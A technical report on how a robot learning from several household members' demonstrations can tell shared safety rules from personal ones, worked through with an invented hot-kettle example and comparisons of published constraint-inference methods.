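# Separating shared from person-specific safety constraints in multi-demonstrator robot learning

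## What is the robot trying to separate?

In learning from demonstration, a robot learns a skill by watching people perform it instead of following a step-by-step program. Many methods treat the recordings as the work of a single expert, but a household robot watches several people with different habits. Some of their careful habits are rules that everyone in the home follows. Others belong to one person, and a few come from taste, the circumstances of the day or accident. Multi-demonstrator constraint learning tries to sort these habits statistically, so that the robot follows the shared rules with everyone and the personal ones only where they apply.

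The field is young and small, and many of its tools come from research on what people want rather than what they will not do.

### Rewards, constraints and demonstrations

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. The model has a set of states (where the person stands, what they hold, whether it is hot), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these chances don't depend on how the person reached the present state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor can make later rewards count for less. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions in which a person, called the demonstrator, carries out a task. The reward of a trajectory ξ, written R(ξ),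 is the sum of the rewards over its steps.

A constraint is a limit on behavior that holds regardless of what the task rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines it as a set C of state-action pairs that no trajectory may contain. The set can rule out a place, an action, or any situation with a certain feature, such as moving with boiling water near a child. In the paper's example, a general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 km/h, and a particular road adds a legal limit of 100 km/h. The paper also counts the limits of the car's engine as constraints. "Constraint" in this literature therefore covers the impossible as well as the prohibited, so a robot can infer a constraint that is not a safety rule, such as that nobody walks through the refrigerator.

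Constraints come in a hard and a soft form. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give each state-action pair a cost c(s, a) and require that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \epsilon,$$

where γ is the discount factor and ε is a budget. If ε equals the lowest cost possible, usually zero, the constraint is hard and no trajectory may break it. With a larger ε it is soft: some trajectories may run over the budget as long as the average stays within it. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, illustrate the difference with a limit of 3 units of energy, which as a hard constraint binds every single trip and as a soft one binds only the average over all trips.

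Other papers use "soft constraint" differently. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), a soft constraint carries a penalty rather than a budget, and the agent tries to keep the sum of penalties low. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024) uses the term for how a person would like a job done, such as where the ingredients go. This report calls that a personal preference, meaning a difference in what someone wants that enters the model as reward and can be outweighed when enough is at stake.

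Liu and colleagues give a small example in which a constraint and a penalty explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behavior in a new environment. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and a detour earns 9, yet the demonstrator always takes the detour. A constraint that closes the short path explains this, and so does a penalty of, say, 1.5, which lowers the short path's value to 8.5. No demonstration in this environment could distinguish the two explanations. In a new environment where the detour earns only 8, an agent with the constraint still takes the detour, but an agent with the penalty takes the short path because 8.5 is more than 8.

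### The kettle and the maximum-entropy model

In this invented example, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dov live with a small child, and a robot watches them carry a hot kettle from the stove to the table. They can walk 2 m through the child's play corner or 3 m around the counter. The reward is −1 per metre and depends on nothing else, so the short route gets −2 and the long one −3.

A perfect optimizer with no rules would cross the corner every time. People are less regular than that, and the usual way to model them is the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for rewards. Scobee and Sastry carried it over to constraints. In their version the probability of a trajectory is

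$$P(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta R(\xi)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\xi),$$

where the last factor is 1 if the trajectory respects the constraints C and 0 if it breaks one. Z is the sum of the same expression over every available trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β measures how closely the person pursues reward: at β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach the perfect optimizer. Trajectories with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by a fixed factor. The name comes from the derivation. Many distributions reproduce the average features of the observed behavior, and the model takes the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that commits itself to least beyond the data.

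For someone with no rule about the corner, and β = 1, the calculation is

$$P(\text{corner}) = \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2} + e^{-3}} = \frac{0.135}{0.135 + 0.050} \approx 0.73.$$

A person without the rule takes the counter route in the remaining 27% of trips, only because of ordinary irregularity in their behavior. For someone with the rule, the corner trajectory drops out of Z, so the counter route has probability 1.

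The 0.73 depends on β and on which trajectories the modeller lists. With β = 5 it would be 0.99. A second 3 m path around the other end of the counter would lower the 0.73 to 0.58, because the model spreads probability over whole paths. The formula is exact only when the outcomes of actions are certain. When they are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior.

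Their own application is a useful reminder of what the model leaves out when nobody asks about individuals. They fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and its most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the route that the driver really took, against 72% for a model that assumes the fastest route. But they estimated one set of reward weights, a collective one, for all 25. Whatever set one driver apart from another went into the noise. (The result concerns rewards. The study inferred no constraints.)

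### Common rules and personal deviations

To keep people apart, the model needs a separate set of constraints for each of them. Let c_i(s, a) equal 1 if person i treats a state-action pair as off limits and 0 if not. Then

$$c_i(s, a) = c_0(s, a) + d_i(s, a),$$

where c_0 is the set common to the household and d_i is the deviation of person i. Where the deviation is 0, the person simply follows the household. A deviation of +1 adds a prohibition: the household has no rule about the corner, but Ana never takes a hot kettle through it. A deviation of −1 grants an exemption: the household keeps hot kettles out of the corner, but Dov may cross. Both count as personal constraints. For soft constraints the entries can be any cost, and the deviation raises or lowers it.

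A rule from which Dov is exempt is not strictly "shared", since not everybody follows it, so it is better to read c_0 as the household's default. The same facts can also be written in more than one way in this notation. If Ana, Ben and Carla avoid the corner and Dov crosses it, there may be a common rule with one exemption, or no common rule and three personal prohibitions. Both accounts give the same four sets c_i, so choosing between them requires something beyond the formula, typically an assumption that deviations are rare. How far data can help with the choice is a separate question.

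People also differ in what they want. The standard way to model this is to list features φ(ξ), such as metres walked or time taken, and give each person their own weights on them, so that R_i(ξ) = w_i · φ(ξ). A complete description of one person then contains the weights w_i, the constraints c_i and perhaps a personal β.

Published methods seldom let all of this vary at once. The newest work aimed directly at the problem, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026), assumes a single set of hard constraints for everyone and lets only the reward weights differ between types of expert. Its motivating example is city traffic, where aggressive and cautious drivers obey the same speed limits and lane boundaries, but one wants the shortest trip and another the prettier road. The method therefore separates shared constraints from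 personal *preferences*. If one driver follows a strict private rule that other drivers break, the method can only represent that rule as a very strong preference.

The survey by Liu and colleagues separately lists a related case, in which there are several types of agent, each with different constraints. Neither setting divides the constraints into a common part plus deviations. The closest formal equivalent for rewards is in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024), which adds a common-sense reward, the same for every task, to a task reward it assumes is known. It separates what is shared across tasks, not across people. So does *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), where a "shared" constraint, such as not breaking plates, holds whether the robot is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

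### Five explanations for one careful act

Suppose the robot sees Ana carry the kettle the long way round while the child is sitting in the play corner. At least five things could explain her route.

- **A shared constraint.** Nobody in this home takes a hot kettle through the corner.
- **A personal constraint.** Ana never does. The others have no such rule.
- **A personal preference.** Ana dislikes stepping over toys and will walk a little further to avoid it, but not a lot further.
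- **The context or the task.** People go round when the child is there and cut through when the corner is empty. Or Ana meant to collect the cups from the counter on her way, in which case the robot has the wrong reward and no rule is involved.
- **Chance.** Ana has no rule and no particular liking, and this was one of her 27 trips in a hundred.

A safety constraint can depend on context. Liu and colleagues open their survey with cars merging on a highway, where the safe gap between vehicles is small in slow, dense traffic and good weather, and large at high speed or in bad weather. A learner that ignores the weather would infer that drivers follow different rules, when they may all be following the same one.

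The amount of chance in demonstrations also varies from person to person. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) studies people who steer a mobile robot by remote control. Some steer badly, so the robot doesn't follow the path they wanted. The method therefore estimates each person's skill together with their preferences. In the kitchen, a low β also makes a person's routes a less reliable sign of their preferences. With β = 0.2, a person without any rule takes the counter route in 45% of trips, so they can look quite careful.

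The table gives the model's probability of the counter route under each explanation, for this trip and three others that the robot might see. Under the preference explanation, Ana alone attaches an extra penalty of 2 to the corner. Under the context explanation, everyone follows a rule while the child is there.

| Explanation | Ana, child in the corner | Ben, child in the corner | Ana, corner empty | Ana, child in the corner, counter route 6 m long |
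|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal constraint | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal preference | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Context | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Chance | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The trip the robot saw does little to separate the explanations. Three of them give it the same probability, and it is only about 3.7 times less likely under chance than under a strict rule. The explanations differ mainly in the other columns, which cover what Ben does, what Ana does when the child is away, and what she does when being careful becomes burdensome.

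Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a demonstrated behavior obeys a constraint, maximizes a reward, or does both. They therefore assume that the reward is given, as does much work on constraint inference, which infers constraints from the rewarding options that people did not take. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that such methods need someone to separate task from safety in advance, whereas real human feedback mixes the two in unknown proportions. The paper uses people's comparisons between behaviors rather than demonstrations, but its objection also applies in the kitchen, where the robot is not given Ana's reward function.

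### What a wrong split costs

If the corner rule is Ana's alone and the robot imposes it on everyone, the robot gets in the way. An extra metre per kettle matters little, but a robot that adopts every prohibition it sees in any of four people has to satisfy all of them, including those that three of the four find pointless. Each further member of the household can only make the list longer. Kim and colleagues describe a related failure in learning from a single task, where the learner can end up forbidding everything the expert did not do, instead of what was unsafe, and then performs poorly once the task changes.

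The opposite mistake endangers people. If the whole household keeps hot kettles out of the corner but the robot treats this as Ana's personal habit, it will stop following the rule when it works for Ben. A robot that imitates the model of an unconstrained person would then carry boiling water past the child on 73 of 100 trips, and one that maximizes reward would do so on every trip.

Treating the rule as a *preference* of the household is a less obvious form of the same error. With the extra cost of 2 from the table, an imitating robot goes around the counter on most trips, so it might appear to follow the rule in a short test. If someone blocks the usual way and the detour grows to 6 m, the robot crosses the corner in 88% of trips.

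## What can be learned by pooling everyone's demonstrations?

The simplest way to learn from Ana, Ben, Carla and Dov is to pool all their trips and ignore who made which. The robot then estimates one set of constraints, as if one person had made every trip. Much of the field works like this by default. Of the 18 approaches that Liu and colleagues tabulate in their survey, 14 assume a single agent.

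Pooling is right for a rule that everybody follows, because the rule can be learned from anyone's trips and four people produce more trips than one. Pooling causes difficulties when only some of the people follow a rule.

### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry provide the standard starting point. They take the reward as given and search for the set of constraints C that makes the observed demonstrations most probable. For a data set D of N independent demonstrations, the maximum-entropy model gives

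$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in D} e^{R(\xi)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\xi),$$

with β absorbed into the reward. If no set of constraints is more plausible than another beforehand, the set that maximizes this likelihood is also the most probable one given the data.

If C forbids something that occurs in any demonstration, one factor becomes 0 and so does the whole product. Otherwise, C affects the likelihood only through Z(C), the sum of e^R over all permitted trajectories, and a smaller Z means a higher likelihood. The best C therefore forbids as much as possible of what an unconstrained person would probably have done, while permitting everything in the demonstrations.

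Suppose the robot sees ten trips with the hot kettle, all around the counter. (This and the other kitchen calculations are invented and use β = 1.) Without a constraint, each trip had a probability of 0.269, so all ten together had a probability of 0.269¹⁰, or about 2 in a million. If the play corner is off limits, the probability is 1. The constraint makes the data about 500,000 times more probable, which is strong evidence that something keeps people out of the corner, provided that the robot has the reward right. But the figure is the same whether the four people shared the trips or Ana made all ten, because a pooled likelihood has no term for the number of people.

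Real problems have far too many combinations of constraints to try them all. Scobee and Sastry therefore build up the set greedily:

1. List the minimal constraints, each of which bans a single state, action or feature.
2. For each one, compute the share of trajectories under the current model that would run into it at least once.
3. Discard the candidates that occur in any demonstration, and pick the remaining one with the largest share.
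4. Check how much closer this ban would bring the model to the data. If the improvement is at or below a threshold, stop. Otherwise add the ban and return to step 2.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how closely the model matches the observed trips. It is the average, over those trips, of the logarithm of the ratio between a trip's observed frequency and its probability under the model. In the kettle example, it drops from 1.31 to 0 when the algorithm closes the corner. The greedy search can miss the best combination of constraints, but after any number of rounds, its constraints cover at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would cover.

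### Why unvisited places look forbidden

Take any current set C and add a ban on a state that no demonstration enters. Every demonstration remains permitted, so the product in the likelihood stays as it was. The ban removes some trajectories from Z. If these had a combined probability p under the model with C, the new sum is (1 − p)Z(C), and

$$\frac{P(D \mid C \text{ with the ban})}{P(D \mid C)} = \left(\frac{Z(C)}{(1-p)\,Z(C)}\right)^N = \frac{1}{(1-p)^N} \ge 1.$$

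So banning an unvisited state never lowers the likelihood, and raises it whenever p is above zero. If the algorithm could choose any set of state-action pairs, it would forbid every pair that does not appear in the demonstrations.

In the greedy version, only the stopping threshold prevents this. Suppose the kitchen has a third route, 5 m long, through the pantry. Nobody has a rule against the pantry; the route is just long. Once the corner is closed, the model gives the pantry route a probability of 12%, so ten trips in a row around the counter are not surprising (28%). Banning the pantry still raises that 28% to 100% and lowers the KL divergence by 0.13. With a threshold of 0.1, the value used for Scobee and Sastry's main results, the algorithm adds the ban. If the pantry route were 6 m long, the improvement would be 0.05 and the algorithm would stop without adding the ban.

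The threshold also ignores how much evidence there is. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because it depends on the distribution of the demonstrations and not on their number, whereas the likelihood of a data set shrinks as the set grows. As a result, one trip around the counter produces the same improvements as ten. After a single trip by Ana, the algorithm would bar everyone from both the corner and the pantry.

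More trips help because they give people more chances to use the pantry, so the probability that nobody does falls from 28% in ten trips to 0.6% in forty. In simulations on a 9-by-9 grid, Scobee and Sastry likewise found that false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations, and also with a higher threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the data closely even though many of its constraints were false. The algorithm also missed a real constraint. Given 100 demonstrations, it did not detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway.

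The researchers also tested the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares, and the researchers estimated the reward from earlier walks through the empty space. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and added three spurious constraints. Pooling the volunteers' walks did no harm because a physical obstacle is the same for everyone, so the experiment does not test what happens when people follow different rules.

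Scobee and Sastry also mention protecting against false constraints by choosing from a library of plausible ones or by penalizing the size of the constraint set. Malik and colleagues' 2021 extension to continuous spaces, which Liu and colleagues describe, takes the second approach. It trains a neural network to estimate how permissible each action is, with an objective that favors fewer prohibitions. Both protections reduce the number of prohibitions, but they don't show who each prohibition applies to.

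### One trip through the corner

Now suppose each of the four people makes ten trips. Thirty-nine trips go around the counter, and on the other one Dov cuts through the corner. Any hard constraint set that includes the corner now has a likelihood of exactly zero. Having no constraint gives a likelihood of 0.269³⁹ × 0.731, or about 4 × 10⁻²³, which is tiny but greater than zero. The algorithm therefore selects no corner rule for the household, and the other three people's thirty trips around the counter cannot change that result.

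Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it perfectly, and they leave relaxing this requirement to future work. In a household, this requirement and the unvisited-state problem cause opposite errors. The method applies Ana's personal rule to everyone if the others never had occasion to break it, but it fails to learn a rule that three people follow if the fourth breaks it once.

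A graded model, such as the one by Malik and colleagues, avoids the zero because it can make the corner unlikely instead of impossible. In the two-route kitchen, the best fit to the forty trips gives a crossing rate of 2.5%. That rate is accurate for the pooled trips but not for any one person, since Dov crossed once in ten trips and the others never did.

### Different errands, the same rules

People in a household also do different jobs, and pooling is most useful when they do. A new errand takes someone to places they didn't need to go for the kettle, and the robot can stop suspecting that those places are forbidden. If Carla fetches flour from the pantry, the robot can drop its false rule against going in there. A new goal also makes other shortcuts attractive, and if people avoid one, that suggests a constraint the robot could not have learned from earlier errands.

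*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method for inferring constraints that hold across tasks from pooled demonstrations. It assumes that the robot knows the cost function of each task (the negative of a reward) and that every demonstration is safe and close to the lowest-cost safe solution. Any lower-cost trajectory that the demonstrator could have taken must then break an unknown constraint. The method samples such trajectories and divides the space into cells. It then looks for maps of the unsafe cells in which every cell that a demonstration visits is safe and every sampled trajectory contains at least one unsafe cell.

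Their smallest example is a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible maps. The table shows how many remain after each of four demonstrations with different starts and goals.

| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited cells are safe | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| The same, plus cheaper untaken trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

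Nobody can narrow down the last three maps, because they differ in two cells and no task on this grid has a better path that passes through only one of them. The problem is worse for larger forbidden regions, where only the outer layer, one step of movement thick, can be proved unsafe. Any path that goes deeper must already have crossed the edge.

This reasoning is stricter than the maximum-entropy model, so it handles disagreement even less well. If the robot treats both people as optimal, Ana's trip around the counter implies that some cell in the corner is unsafe, while Dov's trip through it implies that every cell there is safe, and no map satisfies both. Chou and colleagues have a version for imperfect demonstrators, which they tested on human steering in a driving simulator. It treats a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost is less than 90% of the demonstration's cost, and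 as possibly unsafe if its cost is between 90% and 100%. This version had the highest error in their experiments. It also attributes deviations to imprecision rather than to differences between people.

### Multi-task inverse constraint learning

Kim and colleagues developed a more flexible method for the same setting, which works with neural networks and needs no list of cells. They describe learning as a game between two procedures. The policy player finds the behavior that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then picks a new constraint that penalizes this behavior as much as possible compared with the expert's. The players alternate, and each round reveals another way of earning reward that the expert did not use. For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints produced leads to a policy that earns at least as much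 reward as the expert, and that this policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most an error term that shrinks as the game goes on.

With only one task, the constraint player can still win by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. The multi-task version has one policy player per task, each with its own known reward, and a single constraint player whose constraint applies to all of them. The constraint player may choose only constraints that every task's expert satisfies.

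Kim and colleagues' main experiment uses a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten goals and two starting positions. The robot can pass through the walls, but each step inside one counts as one violation. The learner has to infer the walls from expert demonstrations for all ten goals. Training on one goal produced imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network for each goal and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed. One network trained on all ten goals approximately recovered the maze, and after a single round its policies matched the experts in reward and violations.

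The failure of the combined networks suggests a problem with learning each household member's constraints separately and averaging them afterwards. If each person covers only a small part of the home, each estimate will be full of false constraints, and averaging does not remove them. The evidence is indirect because Kim and colleagues varied the tasks, not the people, and every expert was a policy they had trained under the same true constraint.

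In two simpler tests, with a speed limit and a forbidden half of the plane, the search covered only constraints of the correct form. After ten rounds, the learned limits were off by 0.006 and 0.000, respectively. The method by Chou and colleagues had to be adapted because sampling whole trajectories of more than 1,000 steps was not feasible, and the adapted version was off by 0.246 and 0.311. Even with a nearly exact constraint, the learned policy on the speed task incurred about 22 more units of cost than the expert, compared with about 135 more for the adapted method.

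Kim and colleagues show that identifying a constraint completely requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and that the constraint must reduce the reward each expert can earn. For a 5-by-5 grid with eight possible moves, that would be 200 experts. They consider complete identification too strong a goal, since a robot only needs the right answer in places where its own tasks might give it a reason to go.

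### CoCoRL: staying within what people have shown

All these methods require a known reward for each demonstration. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement. Its method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), allows each demonstrator to pursue a different, unknown goal. It assumes that all demonstrators have the same costs and budgets and stay within those budgets.

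CoCoRL summarizes each demonstrator's policy, meaning their way of choosing actions, by its expected features f(π). These could be how often the person speeds or how often they enter the corner. Costs are weighted sums of the features. If two policies have costs J(π₁) and J(π₂), both at or below a budget ξ, then a policy that mixes their features in proportions λ and 1 − λ has the cost

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \lambda J(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) J(\pi_2) \le \xi.$$

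Every mixture of safe policies is therefore safe, whatever the costs and budgets are. The set of all mixtures is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the shape a rubber band would make around the points f(π). For a new task, the robot looks for the policy in this set with the highest reward. The guarantee requires the demonstrators to be safe, but not skilled. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee, because for any policy outside the hull, there are constraints that all the demonstrations satisfy but that policy violates. If the demonstrators are nearly optimal and their goals are varied enough, the robot eventually loses no reward by staying inside the hull.

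A learned penalty is no substitute for a constraint. In a problem with one state and two actions, where each action may make up at most half of all choices, the only safe behavior is an even split. A reward that makes the even split optimal must value both actions equally, so choosing the same action every time is also optimal, even though it violates the constraint.

CoCoRL's driving test uses a simulated four-way intersection. Speeding and following too closely may each occur in at most 20% of steps, leaving the road in at most 10%, and collisions in at most 5%. The demonstrations came from controllers optimized for different goals and driving styles, not from people. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. This held when the robot had seen only left and right turns and had to drive straight on, and when it learned among defensive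 drivers and then met aggressive ones. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards, usually avoided crashes but broke the speed limit and drove too close to other cars. CoCoRL's safety record is partly due to a fallback that kept the car still before the intersection, earning no reward, when the optimizer found no policy inside the safe set.

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL treats everything unseen as unsafe, so it can only replay mixtures of old behavior and may do very badly on a new task. The car was able to drive straight on, apparently refuting them, only because Lindner and colleagues gave CoCoRL just the four features that the true constraints concern. If "reached the goal straight ahead" had also been a feature, its value would have been zero in every demonstration, and driving straight would have fallen outside the hull. In a home, someone would have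 to tell the robot in advance which features matter for safety.

### Two people with different budgets

The inequality behind CoCoRL contains a single ξ. Kim and colleagues likewise give all their experts one constraint, as do Shah and colleagues.

Suppose that Ana tolerates crossing the corner on at most 20% of kettle trips, perhaps when the child is asleep, and Dov on at most 60%. Each demonstrates up to their own limit, so the hull contains every rate from 0.2 to 0.6. An even mixture crosses on 40% of trips, twice what Ana accepts, and a robot optimizing for speed will choose 60%. Both demonstrations are safe by Dov's budget but only one is safe by Ana's, so the theorem's assumption that every demonstration is safe no longer holds for her.

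The hull also has a lower edge. A robot that never crosses the corner falls outside it, because nobody demonstrated that behavior and the demonstrations don't rule out that walking around the counter is unsafe. Adding a very careful person to the pool is therefore useful even if nobody else behaves like them, because their demonstrations extend the hull to include more cautious behavior.

Ignoring who acted creates another problem that would arise even if Ana lived alone. Her rate of 0.2 is an average over many trips, and the guarantee for estimated features requires a minimum number of trips from each policy. A robot that doesn't record which trips belong together cannot compute that average. If it treats each trip as a separate demonstrator, the points lie at 0 and 1, and the "safe" set includes crossing the corner every time.

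## Can the data show whether a rule is shared or personal?

Even if the robot recorded who made every trip for years and measured each person's habits very precisely, it might still be unable to tell a household rule from a personal one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would always produce different data. Some of the quantities the robot has to estimate are not identifiable, because two explanations predict the same behavior in every situation it has seen. More trips of the same kind don't help in that case, so the robot needs either an assumption or a different kind of trip.

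### Moving a rule from the household to its members

What people do depends on their whole set of constraints, c_i = c_0 + d_i. The robot never sees the common part c_0 and the deviation d_i separately. Take any amount k out of the common part and add it to everyone's deviation:

$$c_i = c_0 + d_i = (c_0 - k) + (d_i + k).$$

If all four people keep hot kettles out of the corner, one shared rule fits the data exactly as well as four identical personal rules. Each person has the same constraints and acts the same way in both cases, so the likelihood is the same.

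A modeller can remove this freedom by convention. One convention is that the deviations sum to zero, which makes c_0 the household average. That is reasonable for soft constraints but odd for hard ones. If Ana, Ben and Carla avoid the corner and Dov crosses it, c_0 is 0.75, which is neither a rule (1) nor the absence of one (0). Another convention is to assume, as before, that deviations are rare, which makes Dov the exception. But a robot that has watched only Ana would then treat all her prohibitions as household rules, because that requires no deviations.

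Constraint learners already depend on a preference of this kind. They generally look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Shah and colleagues avoid the question by treating all hard constraints as shared from the start.

### How the prior decides

A Bayesian model expresses the same kind of preference as a prior, the probability of each explanation before any data. In this invented example, the robot gives a shared corner rule a prior of 0.1. If there is no shared rule, each person has such a rule privately with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Assume that the robot has already established that n people follow the rule. The odds that the rule is shared are then

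$$\frac{0.1}{0.9 \times 0.2^n}.$$

| People who follow the rule | Odds for "shared" | Probability that the rule is shared | Probability that a newcomer follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 36% | 49% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 13.9 | 93% | 95% |
| 4 | 69 | 99% | 99% |

The odds that the rule is shared increase fivefold with each additional person who follows it, because one more person would need to have the same private rule by coincidence. A thousand trips by Ana alone make it certain that she follows the rule, but the odds that it is shared are still 0.56.

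As the last column shows, both explanations lead to the same conduct for people the robot has already observed in the corner, but to different conduct for people it has not observed, such as a guest or a new flatmate, so the distinction matters for them.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Ana taught Ben to go around the counter, their matching habits are not independent, and a factor of five is too large. With a prior of 0.01 for a shared rule and 0.5 for each private one, the odds of a shared rule over four private ones are only 0.16, even when all four people follow the rule.

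The inference about Dov's exemption is even more sensitive to the assumed probabilities. Suppose each person is exempt from a shared rule with probability 0.05, and the robot sees three people follow the rule and Dov break it. A shared rule with one exemption has a weight of 0.1 × 0.95³ × 0.05 = 0.0043, and three private rules have a weight of 0.9 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0058. The odds are 0.74, slightly against a shared rule. If the probability of an exemption is 0.1 instead, the odds are 1.27, slightly in favor. A hierarchical model can estimate these probabilities from the group, although four people provide little evidence.

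### Changing the stakes

As in the earlier case of the 6 m detour, a dislike can pass for a prohibition only while avoiding the corner is cheap. Suppose Ana has no rule but attaches a penalty of 3 to the corner, with the usual cost of 1 per metre and β = 1. When the shortcut saves her m metres, she takes it with probability

$$P(\text{shortcut}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m-3)}}.$$

The probability is 0.12 if it saves 1 m, as in the original kitchen, and 0.88 if it saves 5 m. Under a hard rule, the probability would be 0 in both cases.

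Ten ordinary trips around the counter are therefore weak evidence of a rule, because someone with this dislike would have a 28% chance of going around on all ten. One trip on which Ana goes around even though it adds 5 m is about as informative as 17 ordinary ones.

Varying the distance Ana saves by crossing also separates how much she dislikes crossing (the penalty) from how consistently she behaves (β). When crossing saves 1 m, a penalty of 3 with β = 1 and a penalty of 2 with β = 2 both give a crossing rate of 12%. When it saves 5 m, the rates are 88% and 99.8%.

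However, no finite stake can prove that a rule is absolute. Even with a finite penalty of 10, Ana would take the 5 m shortcut on fewer than 1% of trips, so her refusals show only that her penalty is probably larger than the saving she gave up. This may be enough for a robot that will never face a bigger saving, but it doesn't show what Ana would do in an emergency.

The test is also awkward to arrange in a home. Someone would have to block the short way around the counter and let Ana choose between a long walk and carrying boiling water past the child. An empty kettle would make the test safe, but Ana may carry it past the child because her rule covers only hot kettles.

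### Soft constraints that act like penalties

A soft constraint with a budget can produce exactly the same behavior as a penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to recover the reward when the constraints are known, so their theorems are about rewards. Their demonstrators maximize reward plus a bonus for varied behavior, as in the maximum-entropy model. If at least some behavior satisfies the constraints, a person with reward r and a budget on the cost c acts exactly like a person with reward r − ξc and no budget, for some penalty ξ of zero or more.

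In one example, a person chooses between two options, worth 0 and 2, in a single state. Without a constraint, they would choose the better option 88% of the time, but a constraint caps this at 75%. Someone with no constraint who values that option at only 1.1 would also choose it 75% of the time, so the cap has the same effect as a penalty of 0.9 on the option's value.

The two people differ once conditions change. Without the cap, the first rises to 88% and the second stays at 75%. If the cap remains and the better option becomes worth 2 more, the first stays at 75% and the second rises to 96% by the same formula.

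Liu and colleagues explain that constraint learners usually take the reward as given because of this kind of ambiguity. Doing so with Ana also means assuming that the robot's list of her dislikes is complete, so anything that keeps her out of the corner must be a constraint.

The general theorem describes every reward that fits a demonstrator's behavior. Even without constraints, many rewards fit, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing behavior. It adds some amount to the reward for being in a state and subtracts the discounted amount from the reward for any action that leads there, so the changes cancel over time. When a constraint is active, meaning that the person uses up the whole budget, more rewards fit. The learner can then also add any positive multiple of the constraint's cost to the reward, because the budget keeps the person from acting on the added reward.

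Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward carries over to all nearby transition probabilities and arbitrary budgets only if the learner has determined it up to a constant. With unrestricted rewards, one environment with more than one state is never enough to do this. It becomes possible if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and no combination of those features can reproduce a shaping term or the cost of a constraint. The kitchen violates that condition where the robot needs it to hold, because the reward and the constraint use the same feature. Ana may dislike a hot kettle in the corner, and a rule may also limit it.

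The researchers tested the theory on a simulated 36-cell grid with two restricted areas, giving each learner the expert's exact visit frequencies. A learner without the constraints, but able to assign a reward to every cell, fell short of the expert's objective by 0.01 under the original limits and by 0.59 once the limits were lifted. With the limits lifted, a learner given the constraints fell short by 0.0017. When it could place rewards only on the boundary cells, a restriction that satisfied the feature condition, its shortfall was practically zero.

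### When only one person cooks

In many homes one person does nearly all the cooking. Suppose Ana always carries hot pans around the play corner, while Ben sets the table and carries plates straight through the corner. Ana may be more careful than Ben, or hot pans may need more care than plates. "Ana" and "cooking" always occur together in the data, so a model with one penalty for the person and another for the task can estimate only their sum, however many such dinners are recorded.

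If the demonstrators swap jobs for an evening, the robot gets the two missing combinations. The table covers only the case where people follow their rules strictly and chance plays no part.

| Ana with plates | Ben with hot pans | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Around | Through | Ana's personal rule |
| Through | Around | A rule for hot pans |
| Around | Around | A rule for hot pans, and Ana is careful with plates too |
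| Through | Through | A personal rule of Ana's that covers only hot pans |

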